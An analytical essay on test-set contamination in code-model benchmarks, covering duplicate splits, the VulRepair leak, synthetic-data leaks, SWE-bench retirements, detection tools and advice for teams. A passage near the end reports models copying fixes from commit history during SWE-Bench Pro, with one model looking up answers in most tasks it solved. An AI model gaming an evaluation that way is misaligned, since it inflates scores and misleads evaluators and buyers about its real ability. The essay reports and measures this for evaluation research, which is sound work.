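Pre-training can still expose a model to a test problem more often than fine-tuning does, because the corpus may contain many copies of it. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (Matton, Sherborne and colleagues, 2024) reports a GitHub search that found each HumanEval problem at least 43 times, with a median of 99. Many of the hits were exact duplicates, so a developer who removes duplicates will keep far fewer. But if all 99 copies of a problem stayed in the corpus, one pass of pre-training would give the model 99 exposures to it, while three passes of fine-tuning on one copy would give it three. The shares in the table also don't account for the size of each update, which depends on the learning rate. Fine-tuning contamination should therefore do more harm per exposure, but not necessarily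 more harm in total.

### Copies in both the training and the test split

The oldest measurements come from models with no separate pre-training stage. In the 2010s, researchers usually trained a code model from scratch on one part of a dataset and tested it on another, so any function in both parts was test data in the task's own training set. Allamanis examined ten such datasets in 2018. With a random 60% of the files in the training set, between 5.7% and 77.8% of the test files would have a near-duplicate there, depending on the dataset. Most of the datasets' creators had already removed exact copies, but their checks missed files that differed only in a comment, spacing or a version number.

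He then tested trained models with and without the copied files in the test set:

| Task | Score | With copies | Without copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token in JavaScript | Accuracy | 55.1 | 49.1 |
| Next token in JavaScript, names only | Accuracy | 17.7 | 8.6 |
| Variable names in JavaScript | Accuracy | 55.0 | 34.4 |
| Method names in Java | F1 | 51.0 | 44.7 |
| Descriptions of Python functions | BLEU | 13.9 | 12.3 |

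Copies of test files in the training set doubled the model's accuracy on names. About a quarter of the files in a randomly chosen test set for this JavaScript collection have such a copy. If those files also contain about a quarter of the names, the model must have got around 45% of the names right in them, against 8.6% in the other files. The copies raise accuracy most on names because the names in a new file are hard to guess, while brackets and keywords are easy with or without a copy.

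This comparison is weak if copied files are easier to predict than others, and they may be. Many of the JavaScript duplicates were configuration files or versions of the same file. But Allamanis also trained the next-token model on data without duplicates, and its accuracy on new files was 49.2%, practically the same as with duplicates, so the copies had raised the reported score without making the model better at new code.

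The effect grew with the size of the model's internal vectors, presumably because a larger model can memorise more. Comparing two models on such a dataset can therefore favour the larger one even if it is no better on new code. Splitting the data by project helps, since a project often contains several versions of the same file. In one large Java dataset, this reduced the share of copied test files from 24.1% to 8.9%.

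Copies of training code in a test set don't always make a score misleading. Allamanis gives the example of a tool that restores meaningful names to obfuscated JavaScript. Its users often submit code bundled with well-known libraries, so the tool often processes code that was in its training data. A test set without copies would understate how useful the tool is.

### Possible copies in the RoBERTa and GPT-2 experiment

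Two of the ten datasets matter for the null result of Yang and colleagues, who fine-tuned on CONCODE and a corpus of Python functions with descriptions. CONCODE had by far the highest duplication rate, at 77.8%. The rate was 11.2% for the first version of the Python corpus, which is the same size as the one Yang and colleagues used.

Copies of the test items in these fine-tuning sets could have hidden an effect of pre-training contamination, the same objection that came up for TL-CodeSum.

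The objection is probably weaker for CONCODE than it looks from the 77.8% figure, which assumes a random split. The split that researchers normally use may have far fewer copies. RoBERTa's CrystalBLEU of 13.24 is also evidence against widespread copying. A model that had trained 50 times on the answers to most test questions should score much higher, unless the copied code came with different descriptions. Yang and colleagues could settle the matter by searching their fine-tuning sets for the test items and separately scoring those that don't appear there.

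### Half of a vulnerability repair test set

The clearest case in pre-trained code models is VulRepair, a version of CodeT5 fine-tuned to repair security flaws in C and C++ functions. Its developers merged two collections of repaired flaws, Big-Vul and CVEfixes, and split the result at random. The collections overlap heavily, so many repairs ended up in both the training and the test set. *Multi-LLM Collaboration + Data-Centric Innovation = 2x Better Vulnerability Repair* (2024) points out that the developers seem to have assumed the two collections had no items in common.

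In *R+R*, Yadav and Wilson (2025) became suspicious when they saw that individual repairs by the model required information found only in the repaired code. After they removed duplicates within each set, 796 of the 1,615 distinct test items (49%) also appeared in the training set. Fine-tuning could run for up to 75 passes, so the model may have seen each of those answers up to 75 times.

They retrained VulRepair and three other models with six random seeds each. In one version of the experiment they deleted the shared items from the training set, and in another they deleted them from the test set. The scores are the percentage of repairs that match the reference exactly:

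| Model | Original data | Copies deleted from training | Copies deleted from test |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulRepair (CodeT5) | 40.42 | 8.91 | 13.17 |
| CodeBERT | 33.20 | 5.58 | 8.83 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 38.51 | 5.31 | 9.22 |
| UniXcoder | 40.96 | 4.82 | 9.10 |

Deleting the copies from the training set keeps all 1,615 distinct test items but gives the model 15% fewer examples to learn from. If the copies are deleted from the test set instead, the model keeps all its distinct training examples, but the remaining test items may be harder. Scores collapse both ways, and each method avoids the other's flaw, so neither flaw can be the main cause. Chance can't be the main cause either, because VulRepair scored 35% with its worst seed on the original data and 10.5% with its best seed when the copies were removed from training.

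The two versions together give a rough estimate of the contamination gap on the leaked items alone. If the original model solved 13.17% of the 819 items without copies, it must have solved about 68% of the 796 leaked items to reach 40.42% overall. The model trained without copies solved 144 of all 1,615 items. Even if all 144 were leaked items, that is only 18% of the 796. The gap on the leaked items is therefore at least about 50 points.

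Exact matching partly explains the size of this gap, because it favours memorised wording even more than BLEU does. Testing whether the repaired program works would probably show a smaller gap.

The leak also changed how the models ranked. UniXcoder narrowly ranked first on the original data but last after Yadav and Wilson deleted the copies from the training set. CodeBERT moved from last to second.

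### Duplicates, wrong labels and later test code

Vulnerability datasets have other faults besides duplicates, and cleaning often removes several at once. Some VulRepair items occur twice with the same code but different tags for the type of flaw. When Yadav and Wilson also removed those, VulRepair's score fell further, to 7.14% with deletions from the training set and 10.27% with deletions from the test set. These items are better understood as further duplicates than as inconsistent labels, as Yadav and Wilson describe them, because the code and its repair are the same in both copies and the model can still memorise the answer. The training set also shrank again, which may account for some of the drop.

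The test set also contains label errors. Yadav and Wilson checked 68 of the remaining test items by hand and found that only 30 were labelled with the right type of flaw and only 38 contained all the code needed to judge the repair. Only 21 passed both checks, which they considered too few for firm conclusions about the models. The fall from 40% to 9% came from removing duplicates, and wrong labels played no part in it.

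PrimeVul is less useful for this question because it is a dataset for detecting vulnerable functions rather than repairing them, and because it differs from older datasets in several ways at once. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) introduced it to fix duplicates and inaccurate labels. *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026) describes how PrimeVul also splits the data by date, so that the test functions are newer than the training functions. If a model scores lower on PrimeVul than on an older dataset, the cause may be that it can no longer recite answers, that the labels have changed, or that newer code differs from older code, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

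To find duplicates, the PrimeVul paper removes spaces and line breaks from the code and compares hashes, which are short fingerprints of the remaining text. This finds copies that differ only in formatting, but renaming one variable changes the hash, so some near-duplicates may remain.

*Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023) better isolates the effect of items shared between the fine-tuning and test sets, because it compares the same models' results with those items kept and removed. Removing them lowered recall, the share of vulnerable functions that a model finds, by 7% on the Devign dataset, 15% on Juliet and 92% on D2A. It made no significant difference on Big-Vul.

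VulRepair merged Big-Vul with another collection, which probably created much of the leak. The tasks also differ, since a detector only has to answer yes or no, which it may get right without having trained on a copy, while VulRepair has to reproduce a whole repair.

### Leaks through model-written training data

Developers of larger models can leak test problems into the fine-tuning set without copying any files. Many fine-tune on synthetic data, meaning problems and solutions written by another model. If that model has memorised HumanEval, or if its prompts include benchmark problems as examples, some of its output may be reworded test problems.

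Matton and colleagues found that evol-instruct, a popular set of 110,000 such problems, contains many with the same meaning as a HumanEval problem. When they added it to the fine-tuning data of Cohere's language model Command R, the HumanEval score rose by 9% and the MBPP score by 2%. The score on LBPP, a set of 161 new Python problems they had commissioned, did not change.

LBPP provides the unseen problems here, so the result looks like inflation, but the evidence is suggestive rather than strong. If the 9% means percentage points, it is about 15 of HumanEval's 164 problems, and the 95% interval at such scores is roughly ±7 points with paired items and ±10 without. LBPP is also much harder, because the annotators had to write problems that a strong model could not solve, so real progress on easy problems might not show up there.

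Matton and colleagues also consider an explanation in which nobody leaked a test. The variety of short, self-contained programming exercises is limited, and 110,000 examples may cover most of them. Even then, the score would overstate how well the model handles other kinds of work. Similarly, Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on reworded problems from one half of MBPP improved a model's score on the other half.

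Filters miss most of these leaks, as they did with the MBPP equivalents in Olmo 3's training data. Most filters look for matching runs of words, which works badly for code. For example, "return true if string is float" and "return true if string is verb" differ by one word but need completely different programs. A filter on public data would also miss benchmark problems that arrive through user requests. A company that offers its model online may receive these problems from people testing it, then pay annotators to turn real requests into training examples.

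Developers can also overfit to a benchmark without training on any of it. They often save many versions of a model during training and release the one that scores best on HumanEval. Suppose ten versions are equally good, but each score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the ten scores will on average be about 3 points above the versions' true level. This isn't contamination, because no test item has entered the training data, but it still makes the published score too high.

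Matton and colleagues see signs of such overfitting in how model rankings differ between HumanEval and LBPP. Mistral Large, for example, came first on HumanEval and fifth on LBPP. Many of these changes could be due to chance, because the test sets are small. Mistral Large solved 50% of LBPP, and the two models just above it solved 53% and 54%, a difference of about five or six problems.

### Reasoning models trained on test questions

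The best controlled measurement in larger models comes from mathematics and science. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned two models on worked solutions from a stronger model. For the contaminated version, they included half of the questions from six benchmarks, again with solutions from a stronger model. They then put some of the models through reinforcement learning with GRPO, using either clean questions alone or clean and leaked ones together. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers:

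| Model and later training | Contaminated fine-tuning | Clean fine-tuning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 47.23 | 38.41 | 8.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, clean GRPO | 45.55 | 40.53 | 5.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 40.68 | 33.25 | 7.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, clean GRPO | 41.68 | 35.37 | 6.31 |

Before GRPO, the contaminated version of both models scored 3.6 to 11.7 points higher on all six benchmarks. Some of these benchmarks have only a few dozen questions, so the individual gaps are uncertain, but twelve gaps in the same direction are unlikely to be due to chance. If the scores also cover the unleaked half of the questions, the gap on the leaked half alone could be up to twice as large.

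Later training on clean data reduced the score inflation but did not eliminate it. The paper reports that 7.14 points remained in Qwen after GRPO, but that figure compares a model that had GRPO with one that had not. When both models had the same GRPO, 5.02 points remained. Further training can also cause contamination detection methods to fail, even when the score stays inflated.

Leaking the questions only during GRPO had a much smaller effect. Compared with GRPO on clean questions, it lowered Qwen's average from 40.53 to 39.72 and raised Llama's from 35.37 to 37.59. GRPO never gives the model a written solution, so this result resembles the null results for input-only contamination in pre-training. It suggests that the effect of contamination in fine-tuning depends on whether the answers leak. These runs were short, and longer training might change the result, because the model gradually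 learns from rewards which attempts are right.

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned four finished reasoning models on benchmark questions with worked solutions, and the models' average scores rose by 2.7 to 11.8 points. These gains are measured against the same models before the extra training, so some of the rise may be ordinary improvement.

A code model fine-tuned on a problem's solution may still fail that problem. In *Keep Evaluation Fair*, Zhao et al. (2026) fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder on a quarter of the problems in two code benchmarks and described two of the leaked problems in detail. The model had failed both before fine-tuning. Afterwards it solved one and still failed the other, though its code for both had become more similar to the reference solutions.

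### The missing comparison between stages

These results can stand beside the earlier ones, though only loosely:

| Where the test data was | Training afterwards | Model and task | Gap on leaked benchmark or items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, 20 exposures | Full fine-tuning | CodeT5 design, Java summaries | 1.25 BLEU points |
| Pre-training, 5 copies | Supervised fine-tuning or GRPO | Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, GSM8K | Up to 4 points |
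| Fine-tuning, up to 75 passes | None | CodeT5, vulnerability repair | At least 50 points |
| Fine-tuning | None | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics and science | 8.8 points |
| Fine-tuning | Clean GRPO | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics and science | 5.0 points |

The two CodeT5 rows are the strongest evidence for Yang and colleagues' advice, because they share the same design and the difference between them is very large. But the tasks, scores and numbers of exposures differ. The rows on larger models are much closer together, and the number of exposures could explain the remaining difference as easily as the training stage could.

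No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared the gaps that result when the same test items are placed in pre-training versus fine-tuning. Kocyigit and Yildirim come fairly close, because their continued pre-training used the benchmark's format and a small, constant learning rate like the one at the end of ordinary pre-training. But all their post-training data was clean, as was the fine-tuning data in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*.

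Yang and colleagues could run a simple test of fine-tuning contamination without any new pre-training. They would replace 1,000 of the 10,300 CodeTrans training pairs with the 1,000 test pairs, then fine-tune their clean RoBERTa and GPT-2 as before. RoBERTa's CrystalBLEU on that task is 76, so it would gain 24 points if it reproduced every answer exactly. Paired contamination in pre-training raised its score by 0.09.

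A fuller experiment would use 1,000 programming problems with unit tests, divided at random into 500 to leak and 500 to keep unseen. Half of the repeated runs would swap the two groups, so that a difference in difficulty cancels out. Each run would follow one of four plans:

| Plan | Pre-training data | Fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | No test problems | No test problems |
| Early leak | The 500 leaked problems | No test problems |
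| Late leak | No test problems | The 500 leaked problems |
| Both | The 500 leaked problems | The 500 leaked problems |

The leaked problems would replace the same number of ordinary examples, and every repeat would use new seeds for both stages. Researchers would compare inflation, $G(T) - G(U)$, between the early and late leaks, measured by tests passed and by exact matches.

The experiment needs two exposure settings. In the first, the model would see the test data 20 times in the same format, either in pre-training or in fine-tuning. A larger effect from the late leak would then show that the stage itself matters. The second would use more realistic numbers, such as 100 copies in pre-training against three passes of fine-tuning, to show which leak does more harm in practice. If the early leak did as much harm as the late one in this second setting, the advice to concentrate on fine-tuning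 data would not hold for large models.

A further run would test why timing matters by removing the leaked problems halfway through fine-tuning and continuing on the other examples. If the inflation then fell towards the level of the early leak, the main danger of fine-tuning contamination would be that no clean training follows it. If the inflation stayed high, the more likely cause would be the task format or the leaked problems' larger share of the updates.

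## What this means for choosing and deploying a code model

Yang and colleagues write that deploying a small fine-tuned model "is safe for data contamination of the pre-training stage", and advise teams to worry about their fine-tuning data instead. For large models used without fine-tuning, they conclude that pre-training data matters only where it contains inputs paired with their answers. On their account, developers who clean a pre-training corpus can therefore ignore unpaired or partial copies of benchmark items, and researchers who study translation or test generation can stop building new benchmarks to stay ahead of training cut-off dates.

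### What "safe" could mean

A team might take "safe" to mean that the test score is not inflated, that the model will do as well on the team's own code, or that it will not reproduce anyone's protected or secret code, but the experiments measured only the test score.

RoBERTa scored about 76 on CodeTrans whether or not its pre-training data contained the test items, so contamination did not inflate the score. But all the code in CodeTrans, including the fine-tuning data, comes from four open-source projects. A bank translating its payment system from Java to C# has different libraries and naming habits, and probably much older code. Both versions of RoBERTa could drop to 50 on that code, even with no contamination gap between them.

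Reproducing training code is a separate risk that benchmark scores don't measure. StarCoder2, for instance, could still reproduce some of its pre-training data after fine-tuning. Applying the advice on cleaning too broadly could do harm here. An access key that somebody committed to GitHub by mistake should not stay in the corpus, even though it matches no test answer and will never raise a benchmark score.

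### From a gap on some items to a whole test score

A contamination gap applies only to the contaminated items, while a buyer sees the score for the whole test. If $f$ is the share of contaminated items and the whole gap on them is inflation, then

$$\text{whole-test inflation} = f \times G(T)$$

This is exact for scores that average over items and approximate for a BLEU computed over the whole test set at once. For the models that Hernández López and colleagues trained on the CodeT5 and UniXcoder designs, it gives:

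| Task | Share contaminated | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Prefix tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java to C#, BLEU | 22.4% | 0.03 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Python summaries, BLEU | 14.8% | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Java summaries, BLEU | 13.6% | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Python code search, mean reciprocal rank | 14.8% | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The share doesn't need to be very precise, because false matches don't change the product of the share and the gap. Suppose half of the flagged CodeTrans items only resemble something in CodeSearchNet. The true share is then 11.2%, but the gap on the real copies is twice the measured gap, because the false matches added nothing to the average. Copies that the search missed would add to the product.

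Whether contamination changes the choice of model can depend on the tuning method. In an example with invented scores, contaminated model A scores 81.0 on CodeTrans and clean model B scores 80.0. Correcting for contamination lowers A's score to 80.97 after full fine-tuning and 80.8 after LoRA, so A stays ahead. The LoRA gap is 0.96, so A would stay ahead even if every test item were contaminated. After prefix tuning, A's corrected score is 78.5, so B is ahead.

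That last figure is a poor reason to reject A, though, because much of the prefix-tuning gap probably came from familiarity with the four projects. If so, A is better at CodeTrans, even on unseen items, but the bank would still learn little from that advantage.

When models are pre-trained on the same public code, much of the inflation in their scores cancels out in a comparison between them. CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, UniXcoder and CodeT5 all trained on CodeSearchNet, so a comparison among them is distorted only to the extent that one benefits more from the overlap than another. The inflation does not cancel when one of them is compared with a tool that has no pre-training.

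A release threshold is more fragile than a ranking. If the rule is "at least 80" and a model reaches 80.1 after LoRA, it would have failed without 0.2 points of inflation. But its score on the contaminated items also varied by about 0.9 between fine-tuning runs, so for a team that lets a tenth of a point decide a release, that variation is a bigger problem than contamination.

For a large model and a famous benchmark, the contaminated share may be close to 100%, in which case contamination inflates the whole-test score by nearly the full gap.

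### What to check in each situation

| How the team uses the model | What contamination may do | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, full fine-tuning | Little, unless test items are also in the fine-tuning data | Duplicates between the training and test sets, then overlap with the pre-training corpus |
| Open-weight model with LoRA | Memorised answers may survive the tuning | Scores on private items next to the public ones, and whether the model copies known code |
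| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | A gap that later pre-training had hidden may return | The same private items after every stage, and model-written training data for reworded test problems |
| Large model used by prompt alone | Any public benchmark may be in the training data | A trial on the team's own code |

After LoRA fine-tuning, the checks are partly a precaution, because nobody has compared contaminated and clean large decoders at that stage. They are also partly a precaution after reinforcement learning, because the gaps that reappeared were mostly within the margin of error. Neither check takes much effort once a team has the private items.

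There is little good data on how common each situation is. In a 2025 survey of AI engineers by the investment firm Amplify Partners, 41% fine-tuned the models they used and 70% used retrieval, which adds relevant documents to the prompt. The survey covered all kinds of applications, not only code. *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* describes respondents to the next edition as "a fairly AI-native group", so the 2025 figures are probably too high for companies in general.

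Forrester's *The market is finally making fine-tuned models happen* lists companies that have recently trained open-weight models further on their own data, including Thomson Reuters for law and tax and Travelers for insurance. None of its examples is a code model, but the coding tool Cursor has its own model, Composer 2.5.

I think most teams that write code with AI in 2026 prompt a large model, fewer tune an open-weight one, and full fine-tuning of a hundred-million-parameter model is now used mainly in research and in narrow jobs such as code search. If so, the situation in which Yang and colleagues call deployment safe is the least common of the four.

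Their results for large models also don't apply well to the models used in 2026. They chose LLaMA and StarCoder partly because neither had gone through instruction or preference tuning, and they leave post-trained models to future work. The models programmers prompt today have had a lot of post-training. Someone who only writes prompts is therefore in much the same position as a team that uses supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, except that the model's developer holds all the data.

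### Coding benchmarks dropped in 2026

SWE-bench Verified was the standard test for code models until this year. In each of its 500 tasks, the model has to change the code of an open-source Python project to fix a reported problem, and the change is graded with the project's own tests. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark, and asked other developers to do the same.

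One reason was memorisation. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. Gemini could write out the corrected line when given only a task's identifier. OpenAI does not report how many tasks this worked for, and GPT-5 had been given the answers, although a second model checked that it had not revealed too much.

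The other reason was bad tests. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them (about 82). Many of the tests require a detail that isn't in the task description, such as the name of a helper function.

The two faults make each other worse. In one task from the web framework Django, the tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the description does not ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had introduced the parameter around version 4.1, a fact that appears in the release notes. Release notes contain neither the task nor its solution, so this is at most the partial contamination that Yang and colleagues advise developers to ignore. They scored their models by overlap with a reference, which one remembered name hardly affects, but the same name can decide the result of a test that fails without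 it. This is a single case with no clean model for comparison, but it is a good reason not to extend their advice to benchmarks graded by tests.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. If it solved all of them only because of memorization, then memorization added 6.2 points to its score, about as much as the best published score had risen in the preceding six months (6.0 points). Some of the 31 may have been lucky guesses, and memorization may have helped on other tasks too, so 6.2 points is a rough estimate.

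The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests that OpenAI may have a commercial motive, since contamination can inflate rivals' scores, especially those of open-weight models. That is possible, but OpenAI also found contamination in its own model.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) switched its public dashboard to it, as CAIS explains in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. In July, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Its audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80% must be passing some broken tasks, and these must make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some broken tasks have tests so thin that they accept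 an incomplete fix.

A third problem arises during testing rather than training, when models look up the solutions. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied the solution from the project's commit history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Cursor audited the same behaviour in June and found that Claude Opus 4.8 Max had looked up the fix in 63% of the tasks it solved (Hyrax, 2026). When Cursor removed the history and restricted web access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The model had looked up fixes for about 55% of all tasks, but its score fell by only 14 points, so it could apparently solve most of those tasks without looking.

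### Checks and their limits

An overlap search requires a public pre-training corpus, which rules out most large models. Some corpora come with a search tool. The Stack, which StarCoder trained on, has a compact index for checking whether a given piece of code is in the collection. Hernández López and colleagues recommend running such a search every time, because choosing a different dataset is not enough to rule out overlap. They cite a study that used Python-150 to test how well CodeBERT handles unfamiliar data, although that dataset overlaps with CodeBERT's pre-training data.

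Another recommendation is to delete the overlapping items from the test set. On CodeTrans, this would leave 776 of 1,000 items. These are harder on average, so every model's score would fall, even if the model was not contaminated. The remaining items are fine for comparing models with each other, but the fall in a model's score would not measure how much contamination had inflated it.

Removing duplicates between the fine-tuning and test sets takes less work and has prevented far larger errors, so it should come first for any model that a team fine-tunes itself, though it does not address contamination from pre-training.

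Newly written test items avoid contamination for a time. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) had practising engineers write 100 change requests for 87 open-source projects, published 24 and kept 76 back. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that is not statistically significant. The projects are public, so a model may still have been trained on the code around a task. Testing a hosted model also sends the hidden tasks to the company that trains it. Pigott chose tasks that are hard for current models, so 67% is not the success rate to expect on ordinary requests.

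A private test is usually small, which limits what it can detect. With 100 pass/fail tasks and success rates near 50%, the 95% interval for the difference between two models is about ±10 points, even when both answer the same tasks. With 400 tasks, it is about ±5 points. A test of this size can reveal a large drop from an inflated score, but it can't detect the tenths of a point that LoRA added on CodeTrans.

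It matters who holds the private items. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 with a score of 73.1% on an internal benchmark but disclosed nothing about what the benchmark contains or how it was checked, so nobody outside the company can verify the score. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish an audit trail that includes what reviewers checked and removed, what hidden details the tests require, how the makers guard against leaks, and a second score on the cleaner items where there are any. The second score would help, though the cleaner items may also be harder or easier than the full set.

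Comparing two models reduces that difficulty problem. With invented numbers:

| | Public benchmark | Private tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 55 | 15 |
| Model B | 66 | 57 | 9 |

The private tasks are harder for both models, so A's 15-point drop alone doesn't show contamination. But A drops 6 points more than B, which could be due to contamination or to A being better at the benchmark's particular style. In either case, B looks like the better choice for the private work, provided there are enough tasks to trust a 2-point lead.

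Rewording public items takes less work than writing new ones. But as with LLaMA and StarCoder, new names can make a task harder, and the model may still remember some of the originals. A baseline model that never saw the originals would show how hard the reworded items are without memorization. For a large model, the closest substitute is an older model that finished training before the benchmark appeared, but it will also differ in ability.

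Buyers mainly want to know how well a model will work on their own code, and they can test this directly. A team can take recent changes from its private repositories, restore the code to its state before each change, and ask the model to make the same change. The team has to delete the later commits first, or the model may find the answer there, as Opus 4.8 Max did.

The project's existing tests then need careful checking. In *What the Specification Did Not Say*, Ding (2026) examined a benchmark of 98 tasks and found that 25 had tests that depend on a name or file path that the description omits and a model cannot infer. Groups of tests with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, against 48.4% for comparable groups without one. The problem is rare when someone wrote or screened the tasks with the tests in mind, but it affects a third or more of tasks whose descriptions are release notes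 or summaries written by a model. A company in a hurry will be tempted to use those kinds of descriptions.

### What detection tools can tell

Detection tools are designed to find contaminated items without access to the training data. *SrDetection* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents one for code. The tool uses a language model to write up to ten variants of a test item with different function names, variable names and test cases. It then measures the tested model's perplexity ($e^L$ for an average loss of $L$ per token) on the original and each variant. If the original has the lowest perplexity, the tool flags it as leaked. For one function that computes shipping capacity, the original had a perplexity of 1.71 and the ten variants ranged from 2.03 to 2.76.

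Computing perplexity requires the model's token probabilities, which a team can get from open-weight models but often not from hosted ones. If only the output is available, the tool gives the model the beginning of each version and measures how much of the model's continuation matches the real one.

To test the tool, Li and colleagues trained two models further on one half of a set of programming problems and kept the other half out. Guessing would classify 50% of the items correctly. The tool managed:

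| Passes over the leaked items | Qwen2.5-7B, with probabilities | Llama-3.1-8B, with probabilities | Qwen2.5-7B, output only | Llama-3.1-8B, output only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 70% | 55% | 52% |
| 3 | 89% | 82% | 66% | 63% |
| 5 | 91% | 84% | 82% | 79% |

For a hosted model that met an item once, then, the tool is hardly better than a coin.

The better figures are probably too optimistic as well. Before the experiment, Li and colleagues tried to exclude problems the model might know by removing every problem whose original version was already the easiest for it. But programmers choose sensible names, so an original can be the easiest version even for a model that has never seen it. The filter removed all of those false alarms too. It may have removed a great many problems, since the tool later flagged 70% of the same benchmark, APPS, for the public model Qwen2.5-7B and 48.5% for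 Llama-3.1-8B.

The tool in that survey flagged 58% of the benchmark BigCodeBench as leaked into StarCoder2-3B, which is hard to believe because the model was released in February 2024 and the benchmark came out that June. The model cannot have trained on the benchmark itself, though similar code may already have been public. For MBPP, the tool flagged between about 1% and 15% of the benchmark, depending on the model. With ten variants, the original would be the easiest of the eleven versions about 9% of the time by chance, so these low rates are weak evidence either for or against leakage.

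The experiment also tested the models straight after they had seen the items, with no fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how well the tool works on a model later trained with LoRA or reinforcement learning. Even a correct flag shows only that the model memorised an item, not that memorisation inflated its score. The sensible use is to score several models on flagged and unflagged items separately and see whether one model does better on the flagged items by an unusually large margin.

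### The case for spending the effort elsewhere

Someone with a limited budget could object that most of this effort goes to the wrong place. The sizes of the known errors support the objection. They are on different scales, so only the rough order means anything:

| Source of error | Effect on the whole score |
|---|---|
| Pre-training overlap, CodeTrans, full fine-tuning | 0.03 BLEU points |
| Pre-training overlap, CodeTrans, LoRA | 0.2 BLEU points |
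| Fixes available during the test, SWE-Bench Pro | 14 points |
| Test items in the fine-tuning data, vulnerability repair | At least 25 points |
| Broken tasks, SWE-Bench Pro | About 30% of tasks unreliable |

Based on these figures, a team with a small fine-tuned model should remove duplicates from its own data, and a team testing a large one should fix the tests and block access to the answers. Each should do this well before searching the pre-training corpus. Fixing the tests also reduces the advantage of memorization, because a model gains less from remembering a name once the task states it.

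Removing the affected tests may not change which model a team picks. When Ding removed them, the leaderboard's ranking stayed the same, although scores shifted within individual projects. An imperfect benchmark may therefore be enough for a team that only wants the best of several models.

The objection is strong for small models and weaker for large ones. The smallest figures behind it come from models with about a hundred million parameters, with a fifth of the test contaminated. Nobody has measured the gap between the models most programmers use and clean counterparts, but judging by the 31 nearly impossible tasks, it could be several points. Cleaning the training corpus could matter for these models, but only the developer can do it, so buyers would do better to spend their money on a few hundred private test tasks.

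Developers also save little work by skipping the benchmark items, because they have to search the corpus for keys and passwords anyway and can add a few thousand test items to the same search.
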